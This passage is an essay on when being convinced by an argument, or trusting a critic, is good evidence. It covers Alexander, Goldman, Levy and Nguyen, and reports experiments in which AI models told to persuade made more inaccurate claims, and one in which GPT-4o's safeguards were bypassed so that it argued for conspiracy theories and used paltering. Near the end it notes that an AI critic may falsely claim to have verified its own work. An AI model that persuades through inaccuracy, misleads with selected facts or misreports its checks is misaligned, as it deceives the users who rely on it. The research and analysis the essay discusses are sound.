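The second premise follows from Bayes' rule when the two rates are equal. The first is a factual claim about Alexander, and his way of testing it is sound and requires no knowledge of history. If five incompatible theories all convince you, you have been convinced by at least four arguments with false conclusions. The fourth premise, which he leaves mostly implicit, matters more than it seems to, because without it the argument would justify everyone in keeping whatever they already believed. Alexander points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird.

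He overstates the conclusion when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the person arguing with him was right. Under Bayes' rule, he should leave the probability where it was rather than set it to zero.

Alexander applies the policy to himself only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. For other people he goes much further, saying that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 per cent of people 99 per cent of the time. He supports this with examples rather than measurements. One is that responsible doctors ignore exciting new studies because half or more of medical studies turn out to be wrong. Another is that engineers are common among terrorists, which he suggests may be because clever people who have never been misled by an argument see no reason to distrust one. But he admits that only people who still listen to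 arguments can discover that a belief everyone shares is false.

### Replies to Alexander

In the LessWrong discussion *Epistemic learned helplessness*, one reader replied to Alexander by distinguishing understanding an argument from being unable to counter it. An amateur who works through the fraction m/(m + n) understands why limits can't always be swapped, but one who hears the name of an unfamiliar theorem and can't think of a reply has no reason to be convinced. Another reader objected to Alexander's habit of telling people that their arguments make complete sense when he knows he can't tell whether they do.

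This is good advice for anyone who treats losing an argument as a reason to change their mind. It helps less in Alexander's position, because Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him, as well as leaving him without an answer. People can feel that they understand something when they don't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002, when people rated their own understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices work.

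The first reader also claimed to be able to refute a much cleverer person's false arguments by asking questions, as long as that person couldn't fabricate evidence. Questions do force an arguer to commit to details, which may reveal that the argument is false. But a cleverer arguer is also better at answering questions, and someone who can't check the evidence can't tell whether it was fabricated.

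Another reply was that ignoring arguments prevents you from learning to judge them. Alexander may have been unable to tell good arguments from bad because he was reading only bad ones, and people can get better at this with practice. One of Alexander's defenders answered that most people, in most subjects, still shouldn't trust their ability to filter ideas. Both can be right, because how often true arguments and false ones convince someone varies by subject and changes as the person learns. The amateur may judge arguments about fractions well but be hopeless at judging those about measure theory.

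Several readers discussed why fringe arguments often sound better than orthodox ones. Most people who believe in plate tectonics have never looked up the evidence, whereas someone who thinks the earth is shrinking probably has, if only to attack it. Fringe theories with weak arguments also never become known, so people hear only about the ones that sound good, and finding one of those convincing doesn't help them tell whether it is true.

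Alexander's case differs from that of a person facing a cleverer critic, because his fringe authors had no record of being right. If a critic is known to flag 90 per cent of flawed proofs and 30 per cent of sound ones, and it flags a proof of yours that had a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, that chance rises to 43 per cent, even if you decide that you can't trust your reaction to the explanation. Someone who applied Alexander's policy too broadly would go back to 20 per cent, ignoring the flag as well as the explanation.

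### Methods that made AI systems more persuasive and less accurate

Alexander's first premise can be tested by experiment, and AI systems are convenient subjects because researchers can tell them which side to take. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

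The models were most persuasive when they offered a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved opinions less than the simple instruction did, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions.

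Some kinds of training had a similar effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the second model chose among them. The table shows the effects of this and three other changes.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
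| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making more claims. Among models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater capability need not make a model less truthful. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate.

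Even so, picking the most persuasive of many replies can make persuasion nearly worthless as evidence. If a single argument has a 60 per cent chance of convincing you when the criticism is true and a 20 per cent chance when it is false, being convinced triples the odds that the criticism is true. But if the critic drafts 12 independent arguments, predicts your reaction to each perfectly and shows you the one most likely to work, a false criticism has a 93 per cent chance of convincing you (1 − 0.8¹²) and a true one almost 100. Being convinced then multiplies the odds by only 1.07, even if every sentence you read is accurate. The selection in the experiment was much less effective, but the same calculation applies to a human critic who knows their audience and has time to redraft.

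In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested Alexander's premise more directly by having the same persuader, a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had bypassed, argue both for and against claims known to be false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports that the model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.7 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants thought the model that promoted conspiracies had made stronger arguments and given them more new information. So people who noticed only that an AI system had shifted their belief would have learned almost nothing about which side was right.

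When the researchers told the model to use only factual arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by 67 per cent, to about 4.5 points, while its power to debunk them stayed the same. Persuasion then favoured the truth by nearly three to one. The model's remaining power to promote conspiracies came from paltering, which means arranging true facts so that they give a false impression. Listeners have much more reason to trust their own reaction if they are sure that a persuader must keep to the facts, but they usually can't be sure.

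The psychologist Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is optimistic about the research because the models persuaded people mainly with evidence and courtesy. That is better than flattery or threats, but evidence helps the listener only if it is accurate and fairly chosen. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

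### AI systems against expert persuaders

These experiments didn't show whether AI systems persuade better than skilled people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional charity canvassers, 87 of the best performers from a contest among 1,154 members of the public, and debaters who had at least reached the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Participants weren't told whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

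| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their gain in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance. Their row in the table compares them with the AI systems in the same experiment. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI average.

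The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI systems only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

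Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. The LessWrong reader hoped to defeat clever arguers by questioning them, as long as the arguers couldn't fabricate evidence. These results count against that hope, because participants could ask questions and still mostly didn't notice when a claim was false.

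In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The setting also differed from ordinary criticism. Participants were paid to discuss public policy with a stranger, the persuaders were told to win them over, and many of the issues had no agreed right answer. For someone who asks an AI system to check a proof, the measured false-alarm rates of AI critics are better evidence. Still, the results suggest that a criticism with fifteen points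 will feel stronger than one with two, whether or not the fifteen are true.

### Does persuasive AI undermine belief based on argument?

In philosophy, an undercutting defeater is information that removes the support a reason gave a belief, without showing that the belief is false. In the usual example, from John Pollock, a wall looks red to you, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. In terms of Bayes' rule, an undercutting defeater makes the evidence equally likely whether the belief is true or false, so you return to the probability you started from.

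*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that AI will provide such a defeater for a very wide range of beliefs. Its premises are that AI systems will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that they may well not be reliably truthful, because truthfulness is hard to train. If both are true, convincing arguments for false conclusions will be common. Everyone will then be in Alexander's position, on many subjects besides ancient history, and finding an argument convincing will no longer justify accepting its conclusion.

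The experiments give each premise some support. AI systems already beat expert persuaders in writing, but only by a few points, and only when they can write faster and at greater length. Training and instructions that increased persuasion often reduced accuracy. But larger models were more accurate than smaller ones that had the same later training. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

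If AI systems can argue as convincingly for false conclusions as for true ones, being convinced by an argument can become weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. How much weaker depends on how many of the arguments you meet come from such systems and whether you can tell which ones do. Suppose human arguments convince you 60 per cent of the time when their conclusions are true and 20 per cent when they are false, while AI arguments convince you 95 per cent of the time either way. If all the arguments you heard came from humans, being convinced would multiply the odds of truth by 3. If a tenth come from AI and you can't tell which, it multiplies them by 2.3, and if half do, by about 1.3. If you could identify the AI arguments, your trust in the others would be unaffected.

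Knowing that an argument came from an AI system may not make people much harder to persuade. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that an AI system was involved in a debate were more critical of its arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

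The argument also applies to itself, since anyone it convinces has formed a belief through argument. This is a limited problem because the premises about persuasion and accuracy rest partly on measurements, which readers can accept without being swayed by eloquence. Beliefs that you have checked for yourself, or hold because of a source's track record, also keep their support when feeling convinced is no longer good evidence.

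### McKenna's more measured view

In *Sophistry on steroids*, the philosopher McKenna (2025) doubts that it is irrational to be persuaded by AI. If a chatbot gives you good arguments against raising taxes on the rich, and thinking about them makes you less confident that taxes should rise, you have responded to new evidence in the ordinary way. Many arguments depend on facts and figures that you can't check, so you have to consider whether the source is trustworthy. But people lie and make mistakes too, and McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI less than people.

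It is also unclear what would be better than relying on a chatbot. Hardly anyone can work out their views on most subjects alone. A well-informed, honest friend is a better guide to the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya than a chatbot, but an ill-informed friend is worse, and few people are well informed about everything.

The comparison with human sources helps correct the undercutting argument, which can make convincing falsehoods sound new. McKenna was writing when the evidence suggested that AI systems were about as persuasive as people, and thought human vigilance might prevent them from ever becoming much more persuasive. The 2026 experiments make that harder to believe. There is also now a specific reason to distrust systems that someone has tuned or instructed to persuade, even if it doesn't extend to AI systems in general. And even when it is rational to update on an argument,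 you can update too much. The tax argument is new evidence, but how far it should move you depends on how easily the chatbot could have produced an equally good argument for the other side.

McKenna takes up that last point by comparing AI systems to the Sophists, teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece who became known for arguing any side for a fee. A chatbot will argue on request that eating meat is wrong, harmless, or right. McKenna's main worry is political. People depend on one another for a fair sample of the arguments on each side, and a few companies or governments with the money to run persuasive AI could produce so many arguments for their preferred conclusions that the sample would no longer be fair. This could happen even if each argument were no more persuasive than a human one.

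The same readiness to argue any side is also a problem when someone asks for criticism. If an AI system reports a defect whenever it is asked what is wrong with a proof, its detection rate and its false-alarm rate are both 100 per cent, so its report leaves the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent. The amateur can get some idea of whether this is happening by asking the same system, in a new conversation, to argue that the step on page seven is valid. If that argument is just as convincing as the criticism, the amateur can't rely on being convinced, just as Alexander couldn't with his fringe historians. If it is plainly worse, as a defence of dividing by zero ought to be, then the persuasiveness of the criticism is some evidence that the step is flawed.

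## How can a layperson judge the critic without judging the criticism?

People who can't trust their own reaction to a criticism can still look for evidence about the critic. Jurors, for example, didn't see the crime, but they can learn whether an eyewitness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman asked whether laypeople can similarly judge experts who contradict each other. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

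Goldman had in mind a spectator choosing between two rival experts. Someone who receives criticism is usually a party to the dispute and may have only one critic, so some of his five sources of evidence work less well.

### Claims a layperson can and can't check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the layperson can't tell whether it is true. If the layperson can tell, it is exoteric. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the layperson doesn't know. Others are easy to understand but the layperson can't check them, such as a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day the prediction will become exoteric, because anyone there can look up and see whether it is true.

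Most criticisms contain both exoteric statements, which a layperson can check, and esoteric ones, which a layperson can't. When the mathematician says that the swap of limits on page four is invalid, the amateur can check whether page four contains such a swap, but not whether some theorem permits it. If a critic gets the exoteric part wrong, perhaps by objecting to a line that isn't in the proof, the amateur has a reason to doubt the rest. Getting it right is weaker evidence of skill, since anyone who has read the proof could do that.

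An argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion in two ways. The justification is direct if the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. It is indirect if the listener notices how well the expert argued, infers that she knows the subject better than her opponent, and concludes that she is probably right. Goldman used this distinction against Hardwig, who had stressed that laypeople lack the expert's reasons. Laypeople usually do lack them, but they can have their own reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's.

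### Watching critics argue

A layperson can't tell whether an expert's rebuttals are sound but can see which expert offers them. Goldman thinks that when one expert rebuts all of the other's evidence and the other never answers, this is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first has greater expertise. He puts less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert responds, because coaching can produce both qualities. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom he cites, warned that a witness's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing manner, as they do in court cases. A critic's harsh tone can mislead in the same way.

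Even the pattern of rebuttals is easy to fake. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater will have an answer to everything and will outshine any genuine expert who isn't also a skilled debater. In a reply to the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, Levy adds that laypeople are no better at judging answers to objections than at judging the objections themselves. So a debate may expose someone who doesn't know the subject, but it won't expose a knowledgeable person who argues dishonestly.

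This source of evidence is even weaker when the layperson is one of the debaters. If the amateur can't answer the mathematician, this shows only that the mathematician knows more mathematics, which the amateur already knew. To get the kind of evidence Goldman describes, the amateur would have to find someone as able as the mathematician to defend page four, and see whether the mathematician answers the defence or changes the subject.

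### When does a second critic's agreement count?

Two critics who report the same flaw aren't always better evidence than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when you hear it from a fourth person who got it from the same place as the other three.

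He proved the point with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that the proof has a flaw, X the first critic's report of the flaw, and Y the second critic's. P(X | H) means the probability that the first critic reports a flaw if there is one. Together the two reports multiply the odds of a flaw by

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H)

By the rules of probability, this equals

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

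The left-hand bracket is the weight of the first report alone, so the right-hand bracket is what the second report adds. The right-hand bracket is greater than 1 only if, once the first critic has objected, the second is more likely to object when the flaw is real than when it isn't. A blind follower objects with probability 1 in both cases, so the bracket equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Someone who goes along with the first critic 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the flaw is real, also adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

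The table applies this to a proof with a 20 per cent chance of being flawed. The first critic has the same rates as the duller critic discussed earlier (50 per cent detection, 5 per cent false alarms), so its report of a flaw raises that chance to 71 per cent. The second critic then reports a flaw too.

| What the second critic does | Chance of agreeing if the flaw is real | Chance of agreeing if it isn't | Chance of a flaw after both reports |
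|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the proof without seeing the first report | 50% | 5% | 96% |
| Examines the first critic's objection and catches some mistakes in it | 90% | 60% | 79% |
| Usually goes along with the first critic | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Always goes along with the first critic | 100% | 100% | 71% |

The second row shows that a critic who knows the first one's opinion can still add something, as long as they would sometimes have noticed if it was wrong. If this critic did not agree, the chance of a flaw would fall to 38 per cent. But the layperson learns far more from a critic who hasn't seen the first report, and can arrange this by not mentioning it.

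A majority can therefore be weaker evidence than a minority. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson with a rough idea of how each group forms its beliefs still wouldn't have to side with the creationists. Near-unanimity among critics who are at least partly independent is good evidence, but he thinks a modest majority usually doesn't settle the question, because the layperson rarely knows how reliable or independent each side is.

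Critics can also fail to be independent even when none of them copies another. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, each 90 per cent reliable and impossible to misapply. Dawn uses one method and judges a chick to be female. Millions of people use the other and judge it to be male. You should be undecided, because anyone who knew the millions were using the same method could have predicted that they would all agree. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you have already counted.

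Occasional disagreement doesn't prove independence either. One of Barnett's students rolls a die and copies his neighbour Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with Beth a sixth of the time, but anyone who has seen her answer learns nothing from his except whether he rolled a six.

### Does a follower's trust count as evidence?

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's proof, which persuaded many philosophers, depends on an illegitimate assumption. He agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle that someone who merely follows another person's opinion never adds to the evidence for it.

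Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, reconstruct the objection to Goldman's proof with a weather forecaster. Sensible people believe her forecast of a cold day because they know how often she has been right. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves. If so, their trust in her is evidence that she is reliable, and therefore that the day will be cold. On this reading, Goldman's proof wrongly treats the probability of a cold day as fixed once she has made her forecast.

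The ability to tell who has expertise is called meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and explains what it means for climate science. Even if most climate scientists were relying on a few colleagues' conclusions about global warming, they would have chosen to rely on those colleagues rather than the dissenters, and they are well placed to make that choice.

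A calculation shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose cold and mild days are equally likely, and a forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, or no better than a coin toss. If she forecasts a cold day, the chance of one is 70 per cent. Your neighbour knows nothing about the weather, but he repeats the forecasts of 80 per cent of good forecasters and 20 per cent of bad ones. When he repeats hers, the chance of a cold day rises to 82 per cent. If you had already known that she was good, the chance would have been 90 per cent both before and after he repeated her forecast.

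The neighbour passes Goldman's test. He repeats the forecaster 59 per cent of the time when she is right and 30 per cent when she is wrong, because he tends to avoid bad forecasters, who are wrong more often. Goldman's formula is therefore correct, but someone who defers can still pass the test.

Barnett reaches a similar conclusion with a student, Chad, who satisfies himself that Beth is good at logic and then copies her exam answer. The support for the answer comes from Chad's good opinion of Beth. If he had fallen ill and missed the exam, his opinion would have been just as useful to anyone who knew about it. Someone who already knew his opinion learns nothing more from the copying.

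When a second critic endorses a criticism, a layperson can ask whether they examined the work or trusted the first critic, and what any such trust was based on. An endorsement based on trust adds some evidence if the second critic has seen the first critic's objections hold up for years, but very little if they were just impressed by the first critic's fame.

### Appraisals and credentials

A layperson can also ask other experts what they think of a critic, or check the critic's credentials, which Goldman treats as standardized appraisals. A university awards a degree when its examiners are satisfied that the student has mastered the field's methods and accepted facts. Credentials are therefore another kind of agreement, and they are only as reliable as the field that awards them. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials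 but doubtful expertise.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed ranking people by their credentials, from an undergraduate degree up through a doctorate and active research to major awards. Levy accepts that this sometimes helps, but points out that in long-running disputes both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, once president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was allied with campaigners who set out to create doubt about established science. Such campaigners have also set up their own institutions and prizes resembling the real ones.

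Credentials mostly certify that people can do the work themselves, which is a different skill from finding faults in other people's work. A brilliant researcher may be a poor referee. The best appraisals of a critic probably come from people who have seen how the critic's earlier criticisms turned out, such as a journal editor who has used the same referee for years.

### Interests and biases

If two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, the other is more credible. Goldman adds that interests can distort sincere opinions, and cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, and companies may sponsor studies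 mainly of drugs they already expect to do well. But it does give readers a reason to ask who paid for a favourable report.

An interested party can hide its involvement or make it look harmless. Levy notes that the tobacco industry paid for genuine research into other causes of lung cancer, so its money didn't look corrupting. People can also accuse the other side of having interests. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists need grants. Levy concedes that many scientists depend on grants for their salaries and that the desire to publish has led some to neglect the truth. He thinks the two cases are very different, but that it takes expertise to see why. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to detect, because the other experts a layperson might consult have it too.

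An interest can make a critic report too many defects or too few. A roofer who hopes to be hired for repairs has a motive to report damage that isn't there, but no motive to overlook real damage. If he says your roof is sound, you can be fairly confident that it is. A friend who reads your manuscript may have the opposite bias, so her objections are better evidence than her silence. The amateur can also consider whether the mathematician has a motive to report too many errors or too few. The mathematician gains nothing from an error on page four unless the two are rivals or the mathematician has already announced the error in public.

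### Track records

Goldman says track records may be the layperson's best evidence. He argues that laypeople can check them without already knowing the right answers, because a statement only experts can assess at first (esoteric) can later become one that laypeople can assess too (exoteric). For example, a patient who couldn't have picked the right medicine from tens of thousands can tell afterwards whether the one their doctor chose helped. With so many possible answers, a doctor who is repeatedly right isn't just guessing.

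Laypeople can build on a few such cases. If an expert has a good record, the people she trained probably share some of her skill, and her opinion of other experts is worth having. Goldman therefore treats track records as the basis for relying on credentials and on the number of experts who agree. He admits that track records are often unavailable. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses.

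Criticism is harder to score than forecasting. A forecast of rain proves right or wrong whatever people do, but people usually act on a criticism, and then nobody finds out whether it was true. Levy's example is a mechanic who says your brake pads need replacing. If the new pads work well, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the old ones may have been fine. A mechanic who told every customer to replace their pads would have many satisfied customers despite giving a false alarm to everyone whose pads were fine.

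An editor who rejects a paper because of a referee's objection may never learn whether the objection was sound. A critic's track record is therefore more useful if it includes some cases where people ignored the criticism or someone later settled the matter independently. It should also include the work the critic passed, since missed defects matter as much as false alarms. Specific objections should be counted separately from vague ones, because "there is a mistake somewhere" is much more likely to be right by luck than "line 14 is false when n = 0".

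Experts sometimes can't agree on whether past predictions were right. Levy gives the example of Covid lockdowns, whose benefits depend partly on how much an economic slowdown harms health. Some researchers have linked the recession that began in 2008 to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. Others have found that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. A layperson can't use past predictions to choose between an economist and an epidemiologist if specialists still dispute what happened.

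### Subjects in which only experts can recognise experts

Some subjects may offer laypeople no usable track record. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an ordinary adult can assess, and "subtle" if it doesn't. Car repair is obvious because anyone can check whether the car starts. Number theory is probably subtle, since an outsider can't tell a good proof from gibberish.

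A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Hardly anyone can assess particle physics, but anyone can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physics. A subtle field with no such links is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and the appreciation of art. Other fields are nearly cognitive islands for a time, as high finance perhaps was before the mortgage crash.

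The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral advice is useless because the people who need it can't identify a good adviser. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts. You can be a fairly good judge of moral questions and still have blind spots. If a friend is perceptive about everything you can judge, she is probably perceptive about related matters that you can't. Similarly, the amateur may be good at algebra but poor at limits. If the mathematician's objections to the algebra have all proved right, the amateur has some reason to trust the objection about limits too.

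Someone with partial expertise can even recognise a person with more. Nguyen imagines an academic adviser, Scott, who keeps challenging his student's considered views with new arguments. The student usually comes to see that Scott's arguments are better and that the original views were naive. Because this keeps happening, the student has reason to rate Scott as the more capable of the two. This describes well how people come to trust a demanding teacher, but a very persuasive adviser who was often wrong could produce the same experience. The case for trusting Scott is most convincing when something besides the student's own reaction, such as an experiment or a third person's independent verdict, sometimes confirms that he was right.

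People on a cognitive island choose experts who reflect their own abilities. A person with decent moral judgment will probably choose a decent adviser, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose one who makes him worse. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber and argues that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Criticism is the usual remedy for bad judgment, but people may use that same bad judgment to choose their critics. A writer who is too fond of ornate prose may value only critics who share that taste, and the prose will become more ornate with every draft.

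### Should laypeople stop trying?

Levy's conclusion is more pessimistic and covers all fields. He thinks philosophers should stop looking for rules that tell laypeople which expert to trust. He doesn't deny that Goldman's five sources distinguish good experts from bad ones, or that people use them, but he argues that using them properly in a live dispute takes expertise. Judging whether a consensus is suspicious, for example, requires knowing how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Biologists reasonably take much of evolutionary theory on trust, and a layperson could easily mistake that for groupthink.

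Levy compares laypeople who judge between experts to experts who commit "epistemic trespassing" by passing judgment on a field other than their own. A virologist's opinion on whether a lockdown does more good than harm is unreliable because the question is outside her field. If experts are unreliable outside their fields, Levy argues, laypeople can hardly do better.

In his view, the five sources extend trust people already have. You believe a scientist with a doctorate because you trust the university that awarded it, and you discount a study because a newspaper you trust says a tobacco company paid for it. People who reject climate science do the same with the institutions they trust. They aren't checking credentials less carefully than anyone else, so telling them to check won't help.

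Levy also explains why the sources fail when people most need them. If an easily understood track record could settle a dispute, it would have done so already ("were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now"). Disputes persist when the evidence about the experts is unclear, or when somebody has worked to make it unclear.

That explanation is convincing for public controversies, but it applies much less to private criticism. The mathematician's objections to the amateur's proof haven't been disputed for decades, and no industry is paying to confuse the matter. The amateur may not have asked how often the mathematician's objections turn out to be right, and asking could resolve much of the doubt about whether to trust them.

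The comparison with trespassing is also too strong. Judging which side is more credible can be easier than answering the question in dispute, and Levy allows that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out. He also accepts that a mechanic's repair record is sometimes useful. Goldman is right about cases like that, where the result is visible and the layperson needs little prior trust to interpret it. But as Levy argues, the other four sources depend heavily on whom the layperson already trusts, and someone who starts by trusting the wrong people can apply all of them conscientiously and end up no better off.

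Levy would rather improve the signals that people rely on. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced personal reputation as a way to judge whom to trust. He wants similar institutions for knowledge, though he doesn't specify them. One example would be a public record of how often each critic's objections turned out to be right, which laypeople could use without expertise if they trusted whoever kept it.

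### Applying the five sources to AI critics

The arguments an AI critic gives are probably the least useful of Goldman's five sources of evidence. Goldman's layperson watches for the expert who runs out of replies, but a language model can produce a reply to anything. Having two AI systems debate each other has the same weakness, since neither is likely to run out of replies.

Agreement among AI critics is easy to overrate. If a layperson runs ten copies of one system and all ten report the same error, their agreement adds little evidence, because the copies work the same way and can all make the same mistake. Systems from different companies may also share mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

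Asking one system repeatedly helps if its errors are random. Suppose two systems each flag 90 per cent of invalid steps and 30 per cent of valid ones, and a step has a 20 per cent chance of being invalid. The first system's errors vary independently between attempts, so if it flags the step three times out of three, the chance that the step is invalid rises to 87 per cent. The second system always makes the same mistakes, so the chance is 43 per cent whether it flags the step once or three times. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between. A layperson can estimate where a system falls by giving it several valid steps, each more than once, and checking whether it flags the same ones every time.

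The nearest thing an AI system has to credentials is its score on published tests. These tests mostly measure how well it answers questions, not how well it finds faults. The system earns no fee, but its developer wants people to keep using it, and training may have made it reluctant to displease users. A company that sells both an automatic inspection and the repair has a financial interest in the inspection finding faults.

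An AI critic's track record is much easier for a layperson to measure than a human critic's. Few mathematicians would agree to referee 40 practice proofs so that an amateur could measure their error rates, but an AI system will do it in minutes. The amateur can take 20 proofs from textbooks, make a copy of each with one step made wrong, and submit each of the 40 in a separate conversation. The 20 sound proofs are enough to distinguish a critic that rarely raises false alarms from one that often does. A critic with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a 74 per cent chance of flagging at most one of them, whereas a critic with a rate of 30 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance. Researchers also use planted errors to test critics.

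Levy observes that anyone can tell when ChatGPT has broken down, because it produces nonsense or nothing at all. That test won't catch criticism that is fluent but mistaken. An amateur can catch it by testing the critic on a mix of sound proofs and proofs with planted errors, because the amateur knows in advance which ones are sound.

This kind of test can overstate a system's ability, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and a system that saw the textbook in training may recognise the correct version without checking it. A system that is excellent at finding errors in proofs about limits may also be poor at judging a business plan, so the practice items should resemble the real one as closely as possible. An update is a reason to repeat the test. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the newer of two versions of GPT-4o made a smaller share of accurate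 claims.

Ability in a domain doesn't guarantee honest reporting about it. Suppose an AI system that is good at finding errors in proofs tells the amateur that it has checked every line and confirmed an error by a second method. It may have done neither, even if the error is real.

Testing an AI system with planted errors shows how often its verdicts are right, but not whether its account of how it reached them is true. A layperson shouldn't count that account as extra evidence unless the system shows the check it says it made, or the layperson has tested how often its statements of that kind are true.

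## Can you check a criticism that you could not have made?

When a critic shows the evidence, the recipient has to take less on trust. Once the AI system had pointed out the division by x − 1 on page seven, the amateur could confirm the error without trusting the system. A weaker party can do this more often when faults are much easier to check than to find, and when the critic can break the criticism into pieces small enough to check.

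### Years to find, minutes to check

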